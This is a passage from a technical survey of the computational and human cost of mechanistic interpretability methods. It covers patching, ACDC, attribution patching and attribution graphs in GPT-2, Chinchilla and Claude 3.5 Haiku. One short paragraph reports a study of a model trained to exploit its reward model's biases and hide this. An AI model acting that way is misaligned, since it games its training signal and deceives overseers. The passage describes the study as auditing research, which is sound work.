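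Expert time may not fall much. If Cammarata's estimate held for Gemma 3 27B, 2 to 4 percent of its poles, or about 53,000 to 107,000, would lack an explanation. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take an expert 9,000 to 18,000 hours. Rare concepts add to the work. One layer of this model has only about 43,000 poles, so most rare concepts cannot have their own pole there, and researchers have to work out which combinations represent them. The whole network has about 3.6 trillion possible pairs of poles, too many to check for the kind of hidden combination that worries Nanda. Researchers therefore have to start from a particular behaviour and find the parts that produce it.

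## Activation patching and its approximations: a circuit in GPT-2 small

Activation patching takes a separate forward pass for each model component that researchers test. The standard example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues mapped the circuit by hand, and other researchers have since used it to test faster methods.

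### Patching one head

The model has to predict the next word of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference between the two scores was 3.56.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero) contributes to the answer:

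1. Run the sentence and record the score difference.
2. Run a second sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Save the output of head 9.9 at the last token. No name appears twice in this sentence, so the output cannot show which name to rule out.
3. Run the original sentence again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and let the later layers compute as usual.
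4. Record the score difference again. A large fall means that the head helps the model choose Mary.

Running each sentence once gives the activations for every head, but step 3 has to be repeated for each head, so a full sweep takes 144 forward passes. Patching each head separately at each of the example sentence's 14 tokens takes 2,016 passes.

### How Wang and colleagues found the circuit

A head can affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do, and ordinary patching measures the two effects together. Wang and colleagues separated them with a method called path patching. To measure how one head (the sender) affects a later part of the model (the receiver), they ran the model on the original sentence with the sender's output replaced and all other heads held at their original values, and saved the input that reached the receiver. They then ran the model on the original sentence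 again, changing only that input. This takes two passes for each pair of sender and receiver, or one if the receiver is the final output.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found three late heads, including 9.9, that copy a name to the output. They then looked for heads that influence where these three attend, and found four that steer them away from the repeated name. Another sweep found the heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. It finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. With all other heads switched off, it keeps 87 percent of the score difference. A later section covers how to check whether such a circuit is correct.

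Patching showed which heads mattered but not what they did, so for each group the researchers had to study which tokens the heads attended to, guess the heads' function and design a test of that guess. For the copying heads, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The researchers omitted some checks on other groups for lack of time and left the detailed role of the MLPs for later work.

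The circuit did help the researchers predict a mistake. The model uses repetition to rule out the wrong name, so they inserted a sentence that repeated the right one, such as "Mary had a good day." The model then preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. They acknowledged that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

Single patches can understate a head's importance. When the researchers switched off all three copying heads at once, the score difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. To find such backups systematically, a researcher would have to patch heads in combination. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 487,000 groups of three.

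### Connections and features need more passes

A circuit also includes the connections between components. Each attention head has three inputs from the residual stream. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Every earlier head and MLP contributes to all three inputs, and each contribution counts as one connection. By this count, GPT-2 small has 32,923 connections, and the number grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. A model with 50 layers of 50 heads has more than 9 million.

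Dictionary features also require many passes. With up to 300 active features per token, as in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, testing each active feature on a 20-token prompt takes up to 6,000 passes for one layer. Testing every connection between the active features of two layers would take up to about 19 million passes, counting only connections from each token to itself and later tokens. Neurons are even more numerous. Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

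### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Take one connection into the current component and replace the activation that passes through it with its value from the second sentence.
2. Run the model and measure how far its output probabilities are from those of the original model.
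3. If this distance has grown by less than a chosen threshold, cut the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. After testing all the component's inputs, move to an earlier component that is still connected.

Each test takes one forward pass on a batch of prompts. On 50 indirect-object sentences, the search took eight minutes on one Nvidia A100. To save time, the researchers gave each head a single input for this run, which reduced the number of connections to about 11,600. ACDC kept nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit, and these were enough to do the task. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took several hours.

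Testing 11,600 connections in eight minutes works out to at least 0.04 seconds per test. Testing 9 million connections would take more than four days, even if each pass were as fast as in GPT-2 small. In a model with 1,000 times as many parameters, testing that many would take roughly 100,000 GPU-hours for one behaviour.

The search can also miss parts of the circuit. In the eight-minute run, ACDC left out 17 of the 26 heads, including two that push against the right answer. With a lower threshold it kept 443 connections and found those two heads, but it also kept heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified. ACDC may have included those extra heads by mistake, or Wang and colleagues may have missed them. Each new threshold or measure of success requires another search. Conmy and colleagues automated only one of the three steps they describe. A person still has to choose the behaviour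 and write the prompts, and work out what each part of the circuit does.

### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching replaces most of these forward passes with calculus. Let n be an activation on the original sentence, n′ its value on the second sentence, and L the score difference. Patching measures L(n′) − L(n), where everything that does not depend on n stays the same. If the change is small, a first-order Taylor expansion treats L as a straight line near n:

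L(n′) ≈ L(n) + (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

The estimated effect of the patch is therefore:

estimated effect = (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

One forward pass on the original sentence gives every n, and one on the second sentence gives every n′. One backward pass gives the gradient ∂L/∂n for every activation, because it works backward from the output, reusing each layer's result to compute the gradients for the layer before it. Each patch then takes only a dot product. The three passes take about as much computation as four forward passes.

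*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the formula to connections. For each connection, they multiplied the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, then kept the connections with the largest estimates. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits were closer than ACDC's to the ones people had mapped.

Attribution patching's estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27 percent of the variance in the real patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects on average. The method can therefore be useful for ranking connections even when its estimates of their effects are inaccurate. Syed and colleagues recommended using it to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

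Attribution patching also can't use ACDC's metric, the distance between the output probabilities of the original and patched models. Before any patch, this distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero and every estimate would be zero.

### Where the estimate fails

A straight line is a bad approximation when the function bends sharply between n and n′. An attention head turns its scores into weights that add up to one. If it chooses between two tokens, and the score of the first is higher by s, the weight on the first is:

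weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose s is 6 on the original sentence and −2 on the second, so that the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119. If full attention to the first token adds 4 to the score difference, the patch lowers the score difference by about 3.5. But the head's attention is saturated at s = 6, where the curve's slope is only about 0.0025, so the estimated fall is 4 × 0.0025 × 8 = 0.08, which makes the head look irrelevant.

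The approximation can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects partly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score difference by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.6 through a later layer, so its real effect is 0.4. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 25%, the estimate is 2.0 − 2.0 = 0.

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* to correct both errors. To correct saturation, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow. In the example, this gives the correct fall of 3.5. Recalculating the weights for all heads and token positions takes less computation than two forward passes. To correct cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When the gradient through the layer that carries the −2.0 is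 set to zero, the estimate becomes 2.0, so the average is no longer zero. Reusing intermediate results can roughly halve the computation for these extra backward passes.

The team tested AtP* on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one example they examined closely, the attention correction accounted for most of the improvement. Blocking layers helped less when the team averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

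The researchers recommend checking components with real patches, starting with those that have the largest estimates. This catches components that the estimate overrates, but not important ones it ranks near the bottom. To look for those, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate an upper limit on how large a missed effect could plausibly be, assuming that the effects of separate patches roughly add up.

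Integrated gradients instead account for the bend in the curve by averaging the gradient at several points between n and n′. In the attention example, averaging over five evenly spaced points gives an estimated fall of 3.55, close to the real 3.51. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Hanna and colleagues with adding this to attribution patching to make circuits more faithful. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes applying every patch partially in each forward pass. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass.

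For one pair of sentences in GPT-2 small, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch each head | 144 | 0 |
| Patch each head at each of 14 tokens | 2,016 | 0 |
| Patch each connection | 32,923 | 0 |
| ACDC | up to 32,923 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients with five points | about 7 | 5 |
| AtP* | fewer than 4 | 13 |

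Patching each head or connection also takes two passes to collect the activations.

### Checking the estimates in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues estimated the effect of ablating each active SAE feature, or setting it to zero, in a production model. They multiplied the feature's activation by the dot product of its direction and the gradient. This doesn't require a second sentence for comparison, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of every feature in the layer. In their case studies, they also ablated every active feature separately, and the estimated and real effects had a correlation of 0.8. The 27 percent of variance that Syed and colleagues reported corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, but they were studying connections in a much smaller model.

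One prompt was about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features with the largest ablation effects on the answer "Sacramento" included ones for Bryant, California, capitals and the Los Angeles Lakers. Eight of the ten features with the largest estimated effects were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects. Ranking features by activation strength worked much less well. Only three of the top ten in that ranking were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, and the Lakers feature ranked 70th.

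Templeton and colleagues called this example "somewhat cherry-picked". The estimates depend on which wrong answer the researcher compares with the right one, and with some choices the method picked out features about trivia questions in general. On some other prompts, it mostly found features for the words in the prompt or the answer, perhaps because the important steps happened in other layers. Attribution graphs, covered in the next section, connect features across layers.

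### Finding circuits without patches or gradients

Connections between features in different layers are hard to test because there are so many of them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from the model's ordinary activations. Its method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on many prompts and predicts each later component from the earlier ones using a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The nonzero coefficients are the circuit's connections.

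The tests of CircuitLasso covered 16 small models with known circuits and the indirect-object task. Its circuits differed from the correct ones by 3.2 connections on average, compared with 3.0 for attribution patching with integrated gradients and 3.6 for plain attribution patching. CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds per task on an A100, compared with 49.1 seconds for the integrated-gradient version and 33.7 for the plain one.

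In a test on Gemma 2 9B, the researchers looked for features that made a classifier rely on gender when it predicted people's professions. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method based on patching. These times do not include reading the features, and the test covered only one layer. The researchers traced features through several layers only in GPT-2 small.

The regression needs no extra passes through the language model, but its computation grows with the square of the dictionary's width. Two dictionaries with 16,384 features each have about 270 million possible connections between them, and two with a million features each have about a trillion. CircuitLasso therefore reduces the computation needed to find circuits of features in modest dictionaries, but computation remains a problem for very wide ones.

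The coefficients also measure correlation, not causation. In GPT-2 small, the method linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often appeared in the same sentences. Confirming that one feature influences another still requires an intervention.

### Different prompts use different circuits

Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences in which the right name came first or second, and described one circuit for both. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 small handles the two cases differently. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit for each prompt from a single forward pass. For each head, it finds the signals from earlier components that made the head attend to a particular token, then repeats this for the heads that sent those signals.

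When the researchers grouped the circuits by similarity, those from GPT-2 small split cleanly into two groups by the order of the names. Head 9.9 is part of the circuits in both groups but receives different signals. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general clues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording than with the order of the names. In a multilingual model, the same components took part in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but many of the signals were specific to one language.

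A circuit mapped from one kind of sentence may not apply to another kind, even when the task is the same. Franco and colleagues used 15 wordings, each in both name orders, for a total of 30 formats. Patching every connection in GPT-2 small on one pair of sentences per format takes about 988,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes 60 forward and 30 backward passes.

The extra circuits also take time to read. On an average indirect-object prompt, ACC++ found 154 signals between components in GPT-2 small and 215 in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers used a language model to describe a large sample of these signals and tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions passed for 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B. At that rate, about 150 signals per Gemma prompt would have no reliable description. Researchers can reduce the work by grouping similar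 prompts and reading one typical circuit from each group, which leaves two circuits for GPT-2 small. But ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to send a signal, so even these circuits are incomplete.

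## Tracing circuits in large models: Chinchilla and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers can find a circuit in GPT-2 small with a few minutes of computation, but someone still has to work out what its parts do. Larger models have more parts and more complicated behaviour. Two projects give an idea of how much expert time it takes to interpret them. A 2023 DeepMind study examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and Anthropic's 2025 work traced single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was its lightweight production model at the time.

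### How Chinchilla picks a letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options labelled A to D. A model has to work out which option is right and then output its letter. The team studied only the second step.

The researchers could not have saved computing power by using a smaller model. When the models had to name the letter of the correct answer, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion version scored 68 percent. The smaller versions did no better than chance even when the question only asked which option matched a given word.

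Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Patching each of them on 128 prompts would take about 666,000 forward passes. The team avoided this by calculating each component's direct contribution to the score of each letter, which takes only one forward pass per prompt for all 5,200 components. Of these, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 percent of the positive contributions.

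The researchers then copied those 45 activations, and no others, from a run on one question into a run on another. Chinchilla mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question.

The team next looked at which tokens each of the 32 heads attended to and sorted the heads into groups. The most interesting are the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Other heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, spread their attention evenly over all four, or seem to strengthen information that is already present. Working backwards, the team found earlier heads that carry information from the text of the right answer to the last token, where the correct letter heads use it to choose the letter.

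### What stayed unexplained

Lieberum and colleagues also studied what information the correct letter heads use. They found they could reduce the heads' queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's position in a list, such as "second item".

The team tested the guess by changing the prompts. Replacing the line breaks with semicolons made no significant difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore seem to use both position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D. The team summarised the heads in a few lines of pseudocode but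 warned that the variable names were only roughly right.

Much of the rest of the circuit remained unknown, including how the meaning of each option collects on its last token and what the individual neurons in the 13 MLPs do. Some results were also contradictory. When the right answer was B, patching almost any of the 45 components alone had a negative effect, and the researchers did not know why.

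"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" calls the manual work "very labor intensive" and asks for more automation, but does not report how many hours the work took. One of its seven authors did most of the experiments, and another extensively redesigned the code to run on large models. The work produced a partial account of the last steps of one narrow task.

### From a prompt to a graph

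Anthropic's approach puts much of the work into building a dictionary of features that researchers can reuse for any prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to use the dictionary to make an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led a model to output a particular token.

Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku began with training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The largest had 30 million features across all layers and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. On an average token, 235 features were active, and the reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. Training takes a lot of computing power, an estimated 3,800 H100 GPU-hours for a CLT with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B, but is needed only once per model.

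Next, they built a replacement model, which uses the CLT's output in place of every MLP's output and leaves the attention heads working as usual. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50 percent of cases, but this often-quoted figure is for a small 18-layer research model, not for Haiku. The test also left out easy tokens, which the original model predicted with more than 80 percent confidence. The 18-layer model's CLT had 10 million features and an error of 11.5 percent, about half the error of Haiku's CLT.

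Because the replacement model fails to match the original half the time, the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the CLT's version as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the model's activations, using their values from that prompt. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly, but only for that prompt.

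With these parts frozen, the features influence one another linearly. If feature s has activation aₛ, its influence on a later feature t is:

influence of s on t = aₛ × w(s→t)

The weight w(s→t) measures how far the directions that s writes point along the direction that t reads, after the residual stream and the frozen attention heads have carried them forward. It extends the transcoder formula of Dunefsky and colleagues to features that write to many layers. The input to t is the sum of the influences from earlier features, error nodes and the words of the prompt, and t switches on if this input passes its threshold.

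One backward pass from a target feature measures how much everything earlier influences it. A 20-token prompt in Haiku would have about 4,700 active features, so the full graph would take about 4,700 backward passes. Patching every pair of features separately could take up to 11 million forward passes. For long prompts, the researchers start from the output and trace back only from the most influential features.

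### Pruning and grouping

The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the next step is to prune it. The program takes the absolute value of each influence and scales the inputs to every feature so that they add up to one. If A is the matrix of these scaled influences, the total influence along paths of every length is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose that a Dallas feature supplies half of a Texas feature's input, and the Texas feature supplies 40 percent of the input to the answer "Austin". The path through Texas then gives the Dallas feature an influence of 0.2 on the answer.

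By default, the program keeps the nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then removes weak connections between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. Ameisen and colleagues show how the setting affects the graph for a prompt where the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph, counting pruned features as errors.

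| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers read the passages that activate each feature, label it, and group features that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". In one acronym prompt, for example, they could group three features that responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They also found their own labels more reliable than machine-written ones.

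People have to group features partly because large dictionaries split concepts into narrow ones. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also tended to get narrower as the CLT got larger. A bigger dictionary captures more of the computation but can leave people with more grouping to do.

### Testing a graph

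The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested theirs by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas features to Texas features to features that promote "Austin", and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

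When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. The experiment holds MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so a direct effect within those layers is almost certain to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. They also often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero did not change the answer enough.

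The method also found evidence that Haiku sometimes plans rhymes in advance, which would have been hard to guess. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and suppressing them changed the ending. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

They also studied a model that others had trained to cater to known biases in the program that scores its answers, and to keep this secret. One feature for these biases was active on all 100 chat prompts, but on only one of the same 100 questions without the chat formatting. The researchers knew in advance which biases to look for. Because this was a different model, they had to train another CLT, with 10 million features.

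### Hours per prompt

According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced researcher can spot the key mechanisms in a good graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Tests can take longer. Anthropic's post for a general audience gives the total as "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Both figures are impressions from people who built the method, not results of timed trials. Still, reading a graph takes far less time than a research project like the one on Chinchilla.

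The method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, though they found this share hard to measure precisely. If researchers spend one to two hours on every prompt, including the failures, each satisfying insight takes four to eight hours of reading. The real figure may be lower, since some failures are probably obvious early. Even the successes explain only a small fraction of what the model does on the prompt.

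Each graph also explains only one output token. At one to two hours per graph, one person would need roughly six months to a year of full-time work to read the graphs for every token of a 1,000-token answer. Most tokens are not worth explaining, but someone has to decide which ones are. Anthropic wants to extend this analysis to the thousands of words in modern models' reasoning, and says this will take a better method and perhaps help from AI in reading the graphs.

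The time spent on Chinchilla produced an account of a whole type of question, while an attribution graph covers one prompt. Combining many graphs into a general explanation takes further work, because different features can play the same role on different prompts.

### Questions the graphs cannot answer

Multiple-choice questions, the subject of the Chinchilla study, are a weak point of attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the answer came from a feature for text that follows "(B)", but not how the model had chosen B. The choice happens in the attention patterns, which the method freezes and does not explain. The researchers found by hand three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these features affected the answer.

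In Chinchilla, the DeepMind team had spent its time on the comparison of queries and keys. Attribution graphs save that time only when attention is not the part of interest. Explaining attention with features requires examining pairs of features, one for the query and one for the key, so the number of possible explanations grows with the square of the number of features.

Other failures come from the dictionary. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with misspellings and odd capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's absence can matter. For example, Haiku seems to decline questions by default and to answer when features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features.

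For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn that if researchers used these methods on a model and found nothing wrong, that would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

### What circuit-tracer made cheap

In May 2025, Anthropic released its method as open-source software. The library, described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs and runs the follow-up interventions. It works from a single prompt, whereas earlier open tools required a dataset and a measure of success for each task.

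Making a graph for Gemma 2 2B requires a graphics processor with about 15 gigabytes of memory, which Google's Colab service offers for free. The library supports models with up to 14 billion parameters, and its developers recommend up to 40 gigabytes for the larger ones. People who do not write code can make graphs for two small models on the website Neuronpedia.

The memory requirement is low because the library keeps the decoder weights on disk and loads them only when needed. By the parameter count given earlier, one of the available CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, with 2.5 million features, has about 84 billion weights, roughly 30 times as many as the model. At two bytes each, they would take up about 170 gigabytes. The library also relies on dictionaries that someone else has already trained.

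Hanna and colleagues used this CLT to repeat the Dallas experiment. Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 44 percent. After they suppressed the Texas features and strengthened the California ones, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 percent, and "Austin" fell to 9 percent.

The library computes the graph but does not interpret it. Its developers call labelling features and grouping them into supernodes "highly manual processes". They add that researchers do not yet know how to combine graphs from many prompts into one account of a task. A student with a free account can now compute a graph that previously only an AI company could have produced, but still needs time and practice to understand it.

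### Can a CLT make a circuit look too short?

Shorter graphs are quicker to read, and CLTs shorten them. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs made with a CLT to graphs made with an ordinary transcoder for each layer, both with 10 million features in total. The average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the ordinary transcoders. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the CLT placed them all in the first layer.

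Critics object that CLTs can also skip steps the model takes. The researchers conceded that this could be happening in their own example, where ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn, an exchange the CLT's graph could not show.

A hand-built network makes the problem easier to see, because its real circuit is known. It receives four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. It does so in two steps:

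1. The first layer has four neurons. One computes ReLU(a − b − 1), and the second does the same with a and b swapped, so one of the two equals 1 if a and b differ. The other two neurons compare c and d in the same way.
2. The second layer adds these four numbers, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

When researchers trained a CLT on this network with a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced every output perfectly, but its second-layer features never activated. Its first-layer features produced the final answer directly, like a lookup table. Ordinary transcoders recovered both steps.

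The CLT's training loss encourages this by penalising each feature according to the length of everything it writes, joined into one vector. A feature that writes a direction of length 1 to each of 16 layers has a joined length of √16 = 4, while 16 separate features, each writing to one layer, have lengths that add up to 16. An active early feature can therefore produce the outputs of later layers at little extra penalty.

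A shorter circuit that is right on ordinary inputs may still fail on inputs unlike those in training. For example, a one-step version of the hand-built network, with four features such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), is right on all 16 ordinary inputs. But if a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the hand-built network outputs 1 and the one-step version outputs 0.

The evidence from real language models is less direct. A CLT for GPT-2 small had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained in the same way had about the same number in every layer. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the influence on the answer came from the first two layers. These results fit the objection but do not prove it, since nobody knows the true circuits and the models may really do much of their computation in early layers.

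Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compared a CLT with a circuit that other researchers had already mapped. In the task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The CLT, which had 589,824 features, matched the model's next token 59 percent of the time, and some of its features promoted larger numbers. The neurons in the known circuit adjusted to the starting year, but Goodfire found that the CLT's most influential features promoted much the same years whatever the starting year, and could not say why.

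Ameisen and colleagues defend CLTs with results from their interventions. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the real model. When they disturbed both the original model and its corrected replacement, the directions of the resulting changes had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1 one layer later, but agreed much less over further layers. Ordinary transcoders did about as well on this test, though their errors built up slightly faster. These results show that CLTs are not clearly worse on average, but a skipped step could still mislead someone studying a particular prompt.

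Penalising each layer's output separately would remove the incentive to skip steps, but in one small trial on a Qwen 3 model, such a penalty hardly changed how active features were spread across the layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the computing power needed for training.

For now, researchers can compare graphs from the CLT and from ordinary transcoders on the same prompt. This doubles the reading, and the transcoder graph has longer paths and more unexplained input. On one prompt, the CLT graph scored 0.61 and the transcoder graph scored 0.37 on a measure of how much of the path from prompt to output runs through features instead of error nodes.

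## The cost of checking that a circuit is correct

A circuit can match the network on every example a researcher tries and still describe the wrong computation, as the one-step version of the hand-built network did. The work needed to rule this out depends on how strong a guarantee the researcher wants. Testing a circuit on sample prompts takes a few hundred forward passes. Guaranteeing that no smaller circuit would work can take more tests than any computer could run. Researchers have so far proved circuits correct on every input only for very small networks. Other proofs cover only short lists of prompts, in networks that researchers rebuilt for the purpose.

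### Tests on sample prompts

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Each test switches off some of the model's heads. The researchers switched off a head by replacing its output with its average over the sentences they had also used for patching, which contain three unrelated names.

Faithfulness measures how close the circuit comes to the whole model in the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong names. For this circuit, the gap was 0.46. Comparing the two on 100 sentences takes 200 forward passes, plus those needed to compute the average activations.

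Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike when both lose the same heads. For every group K of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If a model has two parallel routes to an answer and the circuit includes only one, the circuit is still faithful. But removing that route breaks the circuit, while the model can still reach the answer by the other route. A full test of a 26-head circuit would remove every possible group of heads from both the circuit and the model and compare the results. That is 2²⁶ groups, or about 67 million, which would take about 13 billion forward passes on 100 sentences.

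Wang and colleagues instead tried ten random groups of heads, each class of heads, and ten groups built by a search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random groups and the classes gave small gaps, but the search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's full score difference, so the circuit leaves out something that the model can use.

Minimality means that every head in the circuit matters. For each head, the researchers found a group of other heads, K, and showed that if K was removed first, removing the head as well changed F by at least 1 percent of its original value.

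Checking only faithfulness would have led to a worse explanation. A smaller version of the circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the score of the right answer, had a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, but testing random groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

### How far discovery methods disagree

The score also depends on the prompts used to find and test the circuit. Faithfulness is usually scaled so that a model with everything switched off scores 0 and the whole model scores 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits that attribution patching found in GPT-2, each containing 5 percent of the model's connections. A circuit found on plain two-person sentences scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored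 0.33 on the plain sentences, more than the circuit found on plain sentences did.

Circuits of this size may leave out too much. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients on the same task in GPT-2 small. The circuits this method found reached full accuracy with 30 percent of the connections.

To compare discovery methods fairly, Mueller and colleagues built the benchmark *MIB* (2025), which fixes the models, the prompts and the replacement inputs. Attribution methods and mask optimisation, which trains switches that keep or drop each component, performed best. The benchmark scores each method over a range of circuit sizes, so a method gains little from doing well at only one size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition on this benchmark, combining several methods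 and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well. But the benchmark ranks methods by faithfulness, the criterion that favoured Wang and colleagues' incomplete circuit.

Anani and colleagues turned stability into a guarantee. Their procedure deletes each prompt from the dataset with probability p, runs any discovery method on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if more than a share τ of the runs include it. With 99.9 percent confidence, the result then stays the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where

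r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95, deleting 60 percent of the prompts in each run (p = 0.6) gives a guarantee that covers one change. Covering 59 changes requires deleting 99 percent of the prompts, so the dataset has to be large.

The 1,000 runs take about 2.4 times as long as one, because they share forward and backward passes. For the indirect-object task, the certified circuit had 58 percent fewer connections than the ordinary one and was just as accurate. The guarantee covers the choice of prompts, not the explanation, so a component that the discovery method wrongly includes every time would still pass.

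### Guaranteeing that a circuit is minimal

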